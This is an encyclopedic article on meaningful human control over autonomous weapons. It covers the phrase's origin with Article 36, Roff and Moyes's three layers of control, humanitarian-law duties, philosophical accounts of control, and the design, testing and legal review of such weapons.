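# Meaningful human control over weapons before, during and after the use of force

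## Autonomous weapons, the law of attack and the origin of the phrase

Meaningful human control is the principle that people must keep real control over the use of armed force, even when a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets by itself. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, in an argument over UK defence policy. Diplomats took it up in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In 2016 Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, divided it into three layers of control, which apply before hostilities, during them and after the use of force. Many states and campaigners broadly agree that some human control is necessary, but they disagree about how much is needed and what people should control.

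*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that hit a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. The attack killed at least two combatants, probably the first deaths of their kind. The people who launched the drones chose the area, and software picked the targets inside it. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said.

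### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human intervention. These three tasks are the critical functions. A weapon that is autonomous only in other functions, such as navigation, is not an autonomous weapon in this sense.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, explains how autonomous weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile. A target profile is a general description of a type of target, such as the infrared signature of a class of military vehicle. The user therefore chooses a category, an area and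 a period of time, but not the particular object that will trigger the strike, and will probably not know in advance exactly when or where the strike will come.

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships against incoming missiles and aircraft, is the standard example of a defensive system. The international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that it entered service with the US Navy in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Once the crew has switched it to automatic mode, Phalanx needs no operator input to search for threats, evaluate and track them, fire, and check whether it has destroyed them. The crew can still intervene. Few people object to this degree of automation at sea when a missile is seconds away.

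Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and destroys itself in the attack. Its target profile is the signal of an enemy radar. The operator sends it to a region where such radars may be operating, and when its sensor picks up a matching signal, it dives onto the source. Harpy works on the same logic as Phalanx, but Phalanx stays on the ship and fires at things coming towards it, while Harpy may spend hours over territory that its operator cannot see. What lies around the radar can change in that time.

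Neither weapon depends on artificial intelligence. Air-defence systems generally run on simple, rule-based software, according to ICRC material on the subject, and even a landmine fits the definition, since the victim's weight sets it off long after the person who laid it has gone. A system can also use artificial intelligence without being an autonomous weapon. Project Maven, a US military programme, uses machine learning to find and classify objects in drone video and satellite images, but its output goes to human analysts and it applies no force. Decision-support systems like this raise their own problems of control.

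### The characterization of September 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. The group works by consensus, and on 4 September 2026, after years of disagreement over definitions, it adopted a report. Paragraph 25 characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons ...". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and of causing death by doing so, all "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

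A month later, Sari examined this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, and found that it leaves much unresolved. One difficulty is the phrase "operating together". An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used "functionally integrated combination", which Sari reads as covering only components that the weapon needs to work. A military weather station can send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the weapon under the older wording. The group's chair said that the new phrase means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and these roles can change from one engagement to the next, so nobody could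 list in advance which parts make up the weapon.

The word "capable" widens the scope further. Read literally, it could cover any sensor or computer that might contribute to an autonomous strike, even if it never does. States might then have to put such equipment through a weapons review, the legal check that new weapons require under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (the article the campaign group is named after). Sari could not tell whether the drafters intended this.

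The verb "select" also has an older ambiguity, which Sari takes up in the working paper on target selection. When an operator tells a weapon to find enemy vehicles of a certain type and the weapon finds one, it is unclear which of them selected the target. If selection includes choosing the category, the operator did part of it, and no existing weapon selects targets entirely by itself. If it means only picking out the individual vehicle, the weapon did all of it, but only because the definition leaves out the human contribution. Paragraph 25 does not resolve this ambiguity. The requirement of loss of life makes the characterization narrower than the ICRC's, which covers attacks on objects whether or not anyone dies. Phalanx usually destroys missiles, which have no crew, but it probably still qualifies because it can shoot down a piloted aircraft.

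### The law of attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Much of it applies to individual attacks. Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies many of these rules, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether in offence or defence. The term is therefore broader than in everyday use, and it covers firing a ship's gun to shoot down an incoming missile. Three duties apply to every attack.

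Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Some objects, such as warships and military radars, are military objectives by nature. Others become military objectives only through their use or purpose. A house from which soldiers are firing is a military objective, but it can become civilian again when they leave. People's status can change just as fast. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection from attack only while doing so, and a soldier who surrenders gains it at once. This is why the ICRC is much less worried about autonomous weapons aimed at missiles than about those aimed at people.

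Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. No formula determines when harm becomes excessive. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the paper that launched the phrase "meaningful human control", says that weighing the two requires a moral judgment, and notes that legal scholars and governments disagree even about which harms and advantages to count.

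Precautions are the steps that an attacker must take to spare civilians. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, they include taking constant care to spare the civilian population and doing everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari observes that verification has to come before any judgement of proportionality, because the question of excessive harm arises only once the target is known to be lawful. Verifying the target may not provide the information needed for that judgement. For example, a radar-seeking munition's sensor may correctly establish that a signal comes from a military radar but provide no information about a clinic next door, which someone who knows the area has to supply.

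Article 57 places several of these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The phrase covers both the staff who prepare an attack and the commander who orders it. The ICRC takes it to mean human beings, who remain answerable for the judgement even when a machine does part of the work. Roff and Moyes later based an argument on these words for human control over each attack.

What counts as *one* attack is much less clear. If a weapon strikes five vehicles over three hours, that might be five attacks or one long one, and the attack might begin when the operator activates the weapon or only when a vehicle triggers it. The ICRC considers each engagement of a specific person or object a separate attack that begins at activation, though it acknowledges that views differ. The definition matters because the more a single attack can include, the more destruction one human decision can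 cover.

### Tactical, operational and strategic levels

Military planners divide war into three levels. At the strategic level, political leaders and the most senior commanders set the aims of a war and the limits on how their forces may pursue them. At the operational level, commanders plan campaigns, deciding which battles and strikes will serve those aims. At the tactical level, units such as a ship's crew, a battery or a platoon engage particular targets.

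NATO's procedure for choosing targets, which Sari describes, follows these levels from top to bottom. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, decides which sets of targets planners may consider. Headquarters staff then gather intelligence on candidates, check that they are lawful, and send a prioritized list of approved targets to the commands that will carry out the strikes. Before firing, the tactical operator must still make a positive identification, confirming that the object about to be hit is the one on the list.

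Roff and Moyes place the legal term "attack" at the tactical level. On their view, a general who approves a campaign, or a minister who approves a category of targets, has not thereby exercised control over the attacks that follow. The NATO procedure partly supports this view, since it keeps a check at the lowest level even after several layers of approval. It also shows that people higher up make many of the judgements behind a strike well before any operator sees the target.

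### How the phrase arose

Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. In April 2013 it published a paper responding to what it saw as a contradiction in British policy. On 26 March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and had said that letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be entirely legal, provided that the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

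Article 36 replied that the minister could keep the promise without constraining anything, because some human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so every weapon is under human control in a minimal sense. The group used "meaningful" to exclude that minimal sense. It asked in particular for adequate information for the people planning an attack, a positive action by a human operator to start it, and accountability for the outcome.

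The group also asked for this control over "individual attacks", though it accepted that one attack might include several target objects. It was concerned about weapons that move from one attack to the next when each calls for fresh consideration of the target and its surroundings. It cited existing systems, including Phalanx, and noted the usual argument that such weapons are lawful because the operator understands what the sensor responds to and controls where, or for how long, the weapon is active. British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those limits had to be.

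Roff later described this period in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. It credits Moyes with coining the phrase, and explains the focus on individual attacks as a way to confine autonomous weapons in time and space so that people could anticipate their effects. It also reports that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. This is Roff's recollection of a collaborator's remark, but it fits what happened next, when the phrase spread quickly, partly because it committed nobody to very much.

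By 2016 the vagueness of the phrase "meaningful human control" had become a problem. States had held informal expert meetings under the CCW for three years, and they still used different terms and disagreed about which part of the technology raised concern. The phrase was one of the few points on which they were converging, but a delegate who endorsed it might have meant control over the weapon, the attack or the wider situation. Roff and Moyes had been working together since 2014, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. They wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for the delegates who met in Geneva from 11 to 15 April, in an attempt to make the principle more specific.

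Roff and Moyes started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding why, is not in control in any substantive sense. They did not claim to derive the right amount of control from these premises. They wrote that where to draw the line would be a political decision, and that the word "meaningful" mainly indicated that states still had to make it.

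### The three layers

Roff and Moyes distinguish three layers of control. The ante bellum layer covers designing, developing and acquiring weapons before hostilities, and training the forces that will use them. The in bello layer covers hostilities themselves, when a commander uses a weapon and its accompanying guidance in a particular attack. The post bellum layer covers accountability, meaning the ways to find out who was responsible when something went wrong and to impose consequences. The main worry about autonomous weapons concerns the in bello layer, but Roff and Moyes hold that it cannot be resolved there alone, because a commander depends on earlier design and testing and expects to answer for the result. Their four elements of control, from predictable technology to accountability, are spread across all three layers. In a later essay, Roff stresses that control in this sense consists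 of processes and rules that people create, and has never required direct physical control of the weapon.

The Latin labels refer to times, but they are easy to confuse with the similar names of three doctrines in the ethics and law of war. *Jus ad bellum* concerns when a state may resort to force, and *jus in bello* concerns how it may use force once a conflict has begun. Legal Theory Blog's *Jeutner on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026) draws this distinction and gives international humanitarian law as another name for *jus in bello*. *Jus post bellum* concerns justice at the end of a war, including peace terms, reparations and reconstruction.

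The ante bellum layer is separate from the question of whether a war is justified, since even an aggressor may test its weapons scrupulously. The in bello layer overlaps with *jus in bello*, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to attacks, but only partly. International humanitarian law also requires weapons reviews, which belong to the ante bellum layer because they come before use. The post bellum layer can begin while the war is still going on, for example with a military inquiry into last month's strike.

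The labels are a little loose even when read as times. Roff and Moyes describe the first layer as coming before the start of hostilities, but they also describe the whole scheme as control before, during and after the *use* of a technology in conflict. The second description fits a long war better, because an army may design a new drone, use it and investigate its failures while the fighting continues.

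## What makes human control meaningful

The three layers divide control by time, but this division is useful only if we have some idea of what control is. Roff and Moyes start from two premises, that the use of force needs some human control and that pressing a button when a computer prompts it does not provide that control. Without the second premise, an army could satisfy the first by seating someone beside a fully automatic weapon to press the button.

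These premises rule out two extremes, but most disputed weapons fall between them. The premises do not settle how much a person must understand, or how far that person may be from the harm in distance or time.

Four cases help to test any proposed answer:

- A gun crew fires an artillery shell, which nobody can stop or steer once it has left the barrel.
- A soldier buries an anti-personnel mine, which will explode under whoever steps on it.
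- An operator approves every strike that a computer proposes, without knowing what the computer looks for.
- A pilot bombs a building that an intelligence report describes as a barracks, but the building is a clinic.

Most people would probably say that the gun crew has control and the operator does not, and would hesitate over the other two.

### The four elements

Roff and Moyes started by considering what increases a person's control over technology in general. They identified four elements, which they offered as working tools rather than a complete definition.

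The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. A predictable weapon behaves as expected within known limits, and its predictability depends on storage and maintenance as well as design. A reliable weapon works when needed. Because every tool eventually breaks, it should also fail safely, which engineers call graceful degradation. Transparency means that operators can find out the system's goals and constraints and why it acted as it did, through an interface that suits ordinary users, not just ideal ones in a laboratory. People could still lack control over a weapon with all these qualities, because its effects also depend on where they use it. For example, a missile that homes perfectly on hot engines will hit a bus if the bus has the only hot engine nearby.

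The user therefore needs accurate information about the outcomes to seek and avoid, how the technology works, and the surroundings in which it will operate. Much of this information comes from sensors, manuals and intelligence staff, so the user also needs grounds for trusting it, such as a source's past record or a way to check it. Roff and Moyes warn that these supporting systems can also lead to overconfidence. Control also requires the power to act, which an analyst watching a strike on a screen may lack despite understanding the strike better than anyone.

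The third element is timely human action and a capacity for timely intervention. A person must start the process while the information behind the decision still holds, and someone or something must be able to intervene afterwards. Roff and Moyes allow the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the possible harm. Only an automatic safeguard could intervene within picoseconds, which are trillionths of a second. Timeliness alone is not enough, since an operator who approves everything may act promptly every time.

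The last element is accountability "to a certain standard". After harm occurs, it assigns responsibility to particular people, and it should also extend to the organisations that produced the system. Before any harm, the prospect of consequences gives people a reason to take care. Roff and Moyes want sanctions to match both the wrongdoing and the severity of the harm. But punishing someone does not mean that they had control, since an army can punish a soldier for an explosion that the soldier could neither foresee nor stop.

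Roff and Moyes hold that the elements together make up control, each to a "sufficient" degree, and they concede that sufficiency may be hard to specify. A year earlier, Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a shorter list. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions. They must have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. The weapon must be designed and tested so that operators can control it, and they must be properly trained. The list omits the power to intervene after launch and treats accountability as a result of control rather than a part of it. Unlike Roff and Moyes, it sets a threshold for how much information operators need.

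### Tracking and tracing

Such lists do not fully explain why these ingredients, and not others, amount to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for an explanation in the debate on free will. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia may see that somebody in the street needs help and still be unable to go out. Because the phobia does not respond to reasons, the person is not responsible for staying inside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as one extended decision process, and adapt both conditions to it.

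Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns what the system would do if circumstances were different. If an officer has a reason not to strike a place where there are children, the system tracks that reason if it would hold back when children were there and would not report children when there were none. A system can have a good record without meeting this condition. They cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that had learned to recognise tanks in a similar way might pass every trial and then fail in another season.

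The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, and must also recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The term comes from cases like drunk driving, in which the driver is in no state to control the car when it crashes but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's business, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon for lack of training. This case fails the tracing condition because no single person meets both requirements.

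Control in this sense does not guarantee good conduct. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it, which is why the commander is culpable.

### Three jobs for human control

In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini take three common arguments against autonomous weapons and derive from each a purpose that human control must serve to be meaningful.

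The first purpose of human control is to act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on protected people or cause excessive civilian harm. The second is to secure accountability. International criminal law requires a mental element, such as intent or knowledge, and when a machine does something nobody expected, there may be no person who had either. The third is to keep moral agency with people, so that a person and not a machine makes decisions affecting the life, physical integrity and property of others, including enemy soldiers. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that someone facing a machine cannot appeal to the humanity they would share with a human attacker.

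People need to understand the system to do these jobs. That requires training them not to trust it too much, showing information in terms they can understand, and explaining why the system proposes a particular action. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that the more advanced machine-learning systems of 2019 could not reliably explain their proposals.

People also need to keep certain decisions for themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

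| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can veto |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and settings. For example, they could allow level 4 for Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down incoming rockets.

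This account requires more of people near the time of an attack than tracking and tracing do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a relation between people and a whole system, and that relation could hold even if nobody were watching when the weapon fired.

### Physical control, predictability and the loop

Once a crew has fired an artillery shell, nobody has physical control of it. Roff points out in *Magnifying human confusion* that this is true of every weapon after release, from slings to nuclear weapons, so it doesn't determine whether the crew's control is meaningful. The crew knows its gun, has a report on the target and fires while the report is fresh. The only doubtful element on Roff and Moyes's list is intervention. But the flight is short, and the crew can stop before the next round, which is probably as much as "timely" can mean for such a weapon. The shell itself doesn't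 track anything, but the crew, gun and observer together do, because the crew would have held its fire if the observer had seen civilians. Responsibility traces to whoever ordered the shot, and the case is at level 1 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale. The crew's control would be much weaker if it fired at the same spot on a week-old report, even though it can't stop the shell in either case.

An anti-personnel mine is about as predictable as a weapon can be, since it explodes when somebody steps on it, but the soldier who buries it cannot predict who that will be or when. The soldier's information goes out of date and nobody can intervene, so the mine fails two of the four elements however well it works. Human control also cannot do the first and third jobs that Amoroso and Tamburrini give it, because no person is there to spare a child or to decide that this particular enemy should die.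 Someone might still be held accountable if the army kept good records. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) helps to explain this result. It lists predictability as one of several facets of control, and predictability depends on knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings and on control over the context of use. A mine that its owners guarded behind a marked fence for a few days would do better on all of these counts.

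Under the tracking condition, whether a soldier controls the mine depends on whose reasons are relevant. The mine would kill children and soldiers alike, so it does not track the reasons behind the legal duty of distinction. But a soldier who does not care who dies gets the desired result, and is therefore in control of the mine by the same reasoning that puts the criminal commander in control of an indiscriminate weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can agree on the definition and still disagree about whose reasons are relevant.

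A person can also control a weapon without being able to fully predict its effects. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) notes that a soldier who throws a fragmentation grenade controls it but cannot foresee the path of each fragment. Using a weapon whose effects are too unpredictable may break the legal duty to limit them, but Wood regards that fault as separate from a lack of control.

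Military writing often describes people by their place in a "loop", the cycle of choosing and engaging targets. In Wood's definitions, a human is *in* the loop when taking a direct part in the system's decisions. A human is *on* the loop when the system can engage targets by itself but the human can override it at any time. A system is *off* the loop (or the human is *out of* it) when nobody can guide or override it after launch. A person's place in the loop is a poor guide to whether they have control. The operator who approves everything is in the loop without having control, while the gun crew has control even though it cannot affect its shell after firing. Roff considers the loop an unhelpful construct because it directs attention to buttons and triggers and away from rules and processes.

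Roff and Moyes wrote their second premise to exclude this operator. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also exclude the operator, even though the arrangement is formally at level 3. An operator who doesn't understand the system cannot spot a malfunction, makes no real moral decision, and could truthfully tell a court that the mistake was impossible to see. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that such a person is not in control, but their account leaves open whether somebody else is. If the software tracks the right reasons, and an informed commander set up the arrangement and accepts responsibility for it, then the weapon may be under meaningful human control, and removing the operator would not change that.

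The closest published case to the pilot over the clinic is Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot, who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range and relies entirely on sensors and computers. They hold that this pilot has meaningful control, so relying on machines does not rule it out. It is harder to say whether a pilot acting on false information has control, and Roff and Moyes's paper supports two answers. Their list of elements requires accurate information, which the pilot over the clinic lacks, but their closing summary requires only sufficient confidence in the information, which the pilot may well have. Horowitz and Scharre's wording, "given what they know", also suggests that the pilot over the clinic has control.

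Under the tracking condition, much depends on why the report was wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system is perfect and that somebody must set a reasonable threshold of reliability. A sound intelligence process could still meet that threshold after one clever deception by the enemy, but a target list that nobody had updated for years would not, because the building would have stayed listed as a barracks no matter who had moved in. To explain tracing, they use the example of an airline pilot, who has a duty to check the aircraft's systems before relying on them but cannot inspect everything personally. If the pilot checked properly, responsibility for an accident may trace to the people who designed or maintained the systems. Their equivalents in the bombing case would be the intelligence staff. Amoroso and Tamburrini's fail-safe job does not apply here, because it concerns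 weapons that malfunction and this weapon worked.

The pilot is perhaps best described as having controlled the bomb but not the outcome. Wood draws this distinction for a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing and, despite reasonable care, also kills a civilian inside. Almost no weapon could meet a requirement of control over outcomes, since circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air.

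### Is the phrase empty?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" risked becoming an "empty platitude". The term would only shift the argument to what "meaningful" means, and it could lead diplomats to think they had settled a problem when they had not. They also found that its supporters disagreed about its purpose. Some saw it as a principle of design and use that would help armed forces comply with existing law. Others wanted a new requirement that could prohibit even a weapon able to comply with that law. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who support the principle, described it as "little more than an empty box" in 2019.

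Roff and Moyes used the word "meaningful" mainly to mark a decision that states still had to make. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the term's ambiguity was useful because it helped governments with different positions talk to each other and let them avoid the dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins.

That supports using the phrase to open negotiations, but only weakly supports using it as a rule. A better reply is that people have since given the phrase a good deal of content. The accounts above differ in method, but under all of them the uninformed operator lacks control and the artillery crew can have it. They differ over degree (how much information is sufficient) and authority (whose reasons count). International humanitarian law already includes a standard that is vague about degree, its ban on "excessive" civilian harm. However, that term has a settled place in a treaty,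 which "meaningful human control" lacked when these accounts appeared.

Progress has also been slower than this reply suggests. Roff complained in 2024 that the standards for meaningful control had become "a set of sliding goal posts" and that ten years of work had produced little clarity. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) still describes the concept as "relatively vague and contested" in law.

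### Would a strict reading condemn accepted weapons?

Wood makes nearly the opposite complaint, that some versions of the principle are too definite. If a human must take part in every stage of an engagement, or directly control each attack, the principle is a "ban in disguise". It would prohibit missile defences that fire without waiting for a human. Wood argues that the same logic would make anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and even long-range artillery inherently suspect, because nobody controls them at the moment of impact.

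This is a good objection to anyone who equates human control with direct physical control of the weapon, but Roff and Moyes did not. They required human legal judgement for each attack. Wood has a better case against their requirement that humans be able to intervene, which a weapon that can't be recalled meets only on a generous reading. Wood proposes that limits set before launch can be enough, which raises the separate question of whether every attack needs its own human judgement.

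The comparison with older weapons also has limits. Horowitz and Scharre insist that a usable concept must account for weapons already in use. But a faulty shell normally lands in one wrong place, and they observe that a failure in an autonomous weapon could lead it to attack many wrong targets.

Wood also objects to tracking on the ground that a device can be under control without responding to moral reasons. A thermostat does not respond to its owner's moral reasons, but it is still under the owner's control. If the owner forgets to turn up the heat for a visiting colleague who falls ill in the cold, the owner is at fault. Wood adds that international law nowhere requires weapons to respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the system they have in mind includes the human operators, so the forgetful owner is the part that failed to respond. They also allow people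 to make up for a machine's limits by simplifying its surroundings, for example with separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. Their view is therefore closer to Wood's than the thermostat example suggests, although they say that the autonomous weapons of their day could not track the reasons that the law requires.

Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021) uses the same theory by Fischer and Ravizza but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Schwarz doubts that people can have morally meaningful control over weapons that rely on artificial intelligence, for three reasons. First, people tend to defer to a computer's output, especially under time pressure. Second, operators usually know less about a program than about a human commander. An operator who receives a questionable order may know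 the commander's background and prejudices, and so have grounds to challenge it. The operator usually has no such knowledge of a program, and frequent software updates may upset whatever understanding the operator has built up. Third, some weapons act too fast for anyone to exercise much control during the engagement. Schwarz's examples are Phalanx and SeaRAM, another ship-defence system, which finish their work within seconds.

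If Schwarz is right about speed, some long-accepted weapons lack morally meaningful control, the kind of result Wood considers absurd. One possible reply is that a ship's crew exercises control earlier, when it decides to switch Phalanx to automatic mode. Another is that acceptance does not prove control. People may tolerate Phalanx mainly because it usually shoots at missiles, not because they think its crew makes a considered judgement each time it fires. Roff and Moyes left open how far current practice should shape expectations for the future, listing the question among the points for negotiation. Despite these doubts, Schwarz still values the principle as a legal safeguard that could preserve a minimum of human involvement.

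Schwarz's argument is most convincing for systems that recommend targets to a person who is supposed to think about each one, and Wood largely agrees with it in these cases. Wood distinguishes machines that extend a person's will from machines that people offload their will onto, and puts many decision-support systems in the second group. Wood writes that someone who simply defers to such a system is not meaningfully controlling anything, even if that person makes every final decision to strike.

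## Before hostilities: design, acquisition, legal review and training

An operator can use only the information a weapon displays and the controls built into it. Officers, engineers and lawyers decide both, often before the operator has joined the army, and their decisions make up most of the ante bellum layer. To follow these decisions through one weapon, suppose an army wants a loitering munition that can find and destroy mobile rocket launchers even after the enemy has jammed the munition's radio link.

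### Design for control

The process starts with a requirement, in which military staff state what the weapon must do. Suppose they require a munition that can attack launchers even when jamming cuts its radio link. Without the link, an operator cannot confirm a target or order the munition to stop, so people can control it only through limits they set before launch. If the staff instead required the munition to abandon its attack when it lost the link, an operator could approve every strike, but the army would probably destroy fewer launchers. The staff may make this choice without ever discussing human control.

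The contractor's engineers then turn "rocket launcher" into a target profile. They choose the sensors and, if the software uses machine learning, the images it learns from. From above, a launcher can look much like a lorry carrying pipes. If the training images include few such lorries, the software may never learn to tell the two apart, and a commander who reads in the manual that the munition recognises launchers cannot know this. The engineers also set a threshold, the degree of similarity at which the munition treats an object as a target. With a lower threshold, the munition destroys more launchers but also hits more lorries. Setting it is therefore a judgement about acceptable risk to civilians, which a programmer will make unless the army insists on making it.

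The interface determines what the operator can know. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on the subject. It requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, for example because they show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The interfaces must also report the system's status and give clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. An operator of the munition might see the boundary of the search area, the time remaining and the target profile in use, or only a "ready" light.

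Time and area limits and a means of shutting down matter most for a weapon that nobody can recall. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, or else stop or request further input from the operator. Our munition can't request input once the enemy has jammed the link, so it needs a timer, a geographic boundary and a safe way to end its flight. But the jamming that cuts the radio link may also disrupt satellite navigation, and a boundary that relies on satellite navigation would then fail when the operator can't intervene.

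Designers also affect later investigations, because investigators cannot recover data that the munition never stored. A draft defence bill that the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### What testing can establish

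Testers now run 300 trials of the munition on a range, each with a launcher and several lorries, and it never attacks a lorry. How much does this prove?

Let *p* be the probability that the munition attacks a wrong object in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when *p* is 1%. A munition with a failure rate above 1% would therefore pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time, so if no failures occur, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

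The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but a fairly poor munition can also pass. One that picks a wrong object once in 200 trials on average would complete 300 trials without a failure about 22% of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to lower it to one in 10,000. Few armies could afford to fly that many real munitions. Simulation is much cheaper, and the directive encourages it for testing software changes, but the bound then applies only to the munition's behaviour in the simulator.

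Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the testers ran 30 trials at each of ten sites, and the background at each site entirely determines whether the software confuses lorries with launchers. The 300 trials then count as only ten independent ones, and the 95% bound is about 26%.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those of the test. Three hundred error-free trials in a desert in June are very weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in a wet forest in November, and field conditions can multiply errors. An enemy makes this worse by choosing the conditions. Once it learns that a tarpaulin hides a launcher, or that a certain kind of lorry attracts the munition, it can use both deliberately. The directive rightly requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", but testers can only try the countermeasures they think of, and a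 real enemy will have seen the weapon in action and may find others.

Someone still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states explicitly that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. A 1% bound might be acceptable over an empty desert but not over a town.

In the United States, the armed services run the tests, and a separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, sets standards and checks whether major systems have met them. The Senate draft would make this office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

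### Weapons reviews under Article 36

The munition also needs a weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies to buyers as well as makers, so a state that imports the munition cannot simply rely on the exporter's review.

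Reviewers assess the weapon together with how the armed forces intend to use it. They ask whether a treaty bans this type of weapon, as one bans blinding lasers, and whether the weapon causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. They also ask whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. They judge the weapon by its normal, expected use, since a soldier can use almost any weapon unlawfully.

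Lawyers reviewing a rifle can mostly leave the duty of distinction to the soldier who fires it. With the munition, distinction depends partly on the target profile, so the lawyers need the test results and enough technical help to understand them. Their answer will often be conditional. They might find the munition lawful in open desert, where any large vehicle with tubes is almost certainly a launcher, and unlawful on a busy road. Such a condition protects civilians only if it reaches the people who use the weapon, through its software limits, its manual or their training. Roff and Moyes similarly argue that because predictability depends on the surroundings, developers have to supply guidance and constraints on where a weapon may be used.

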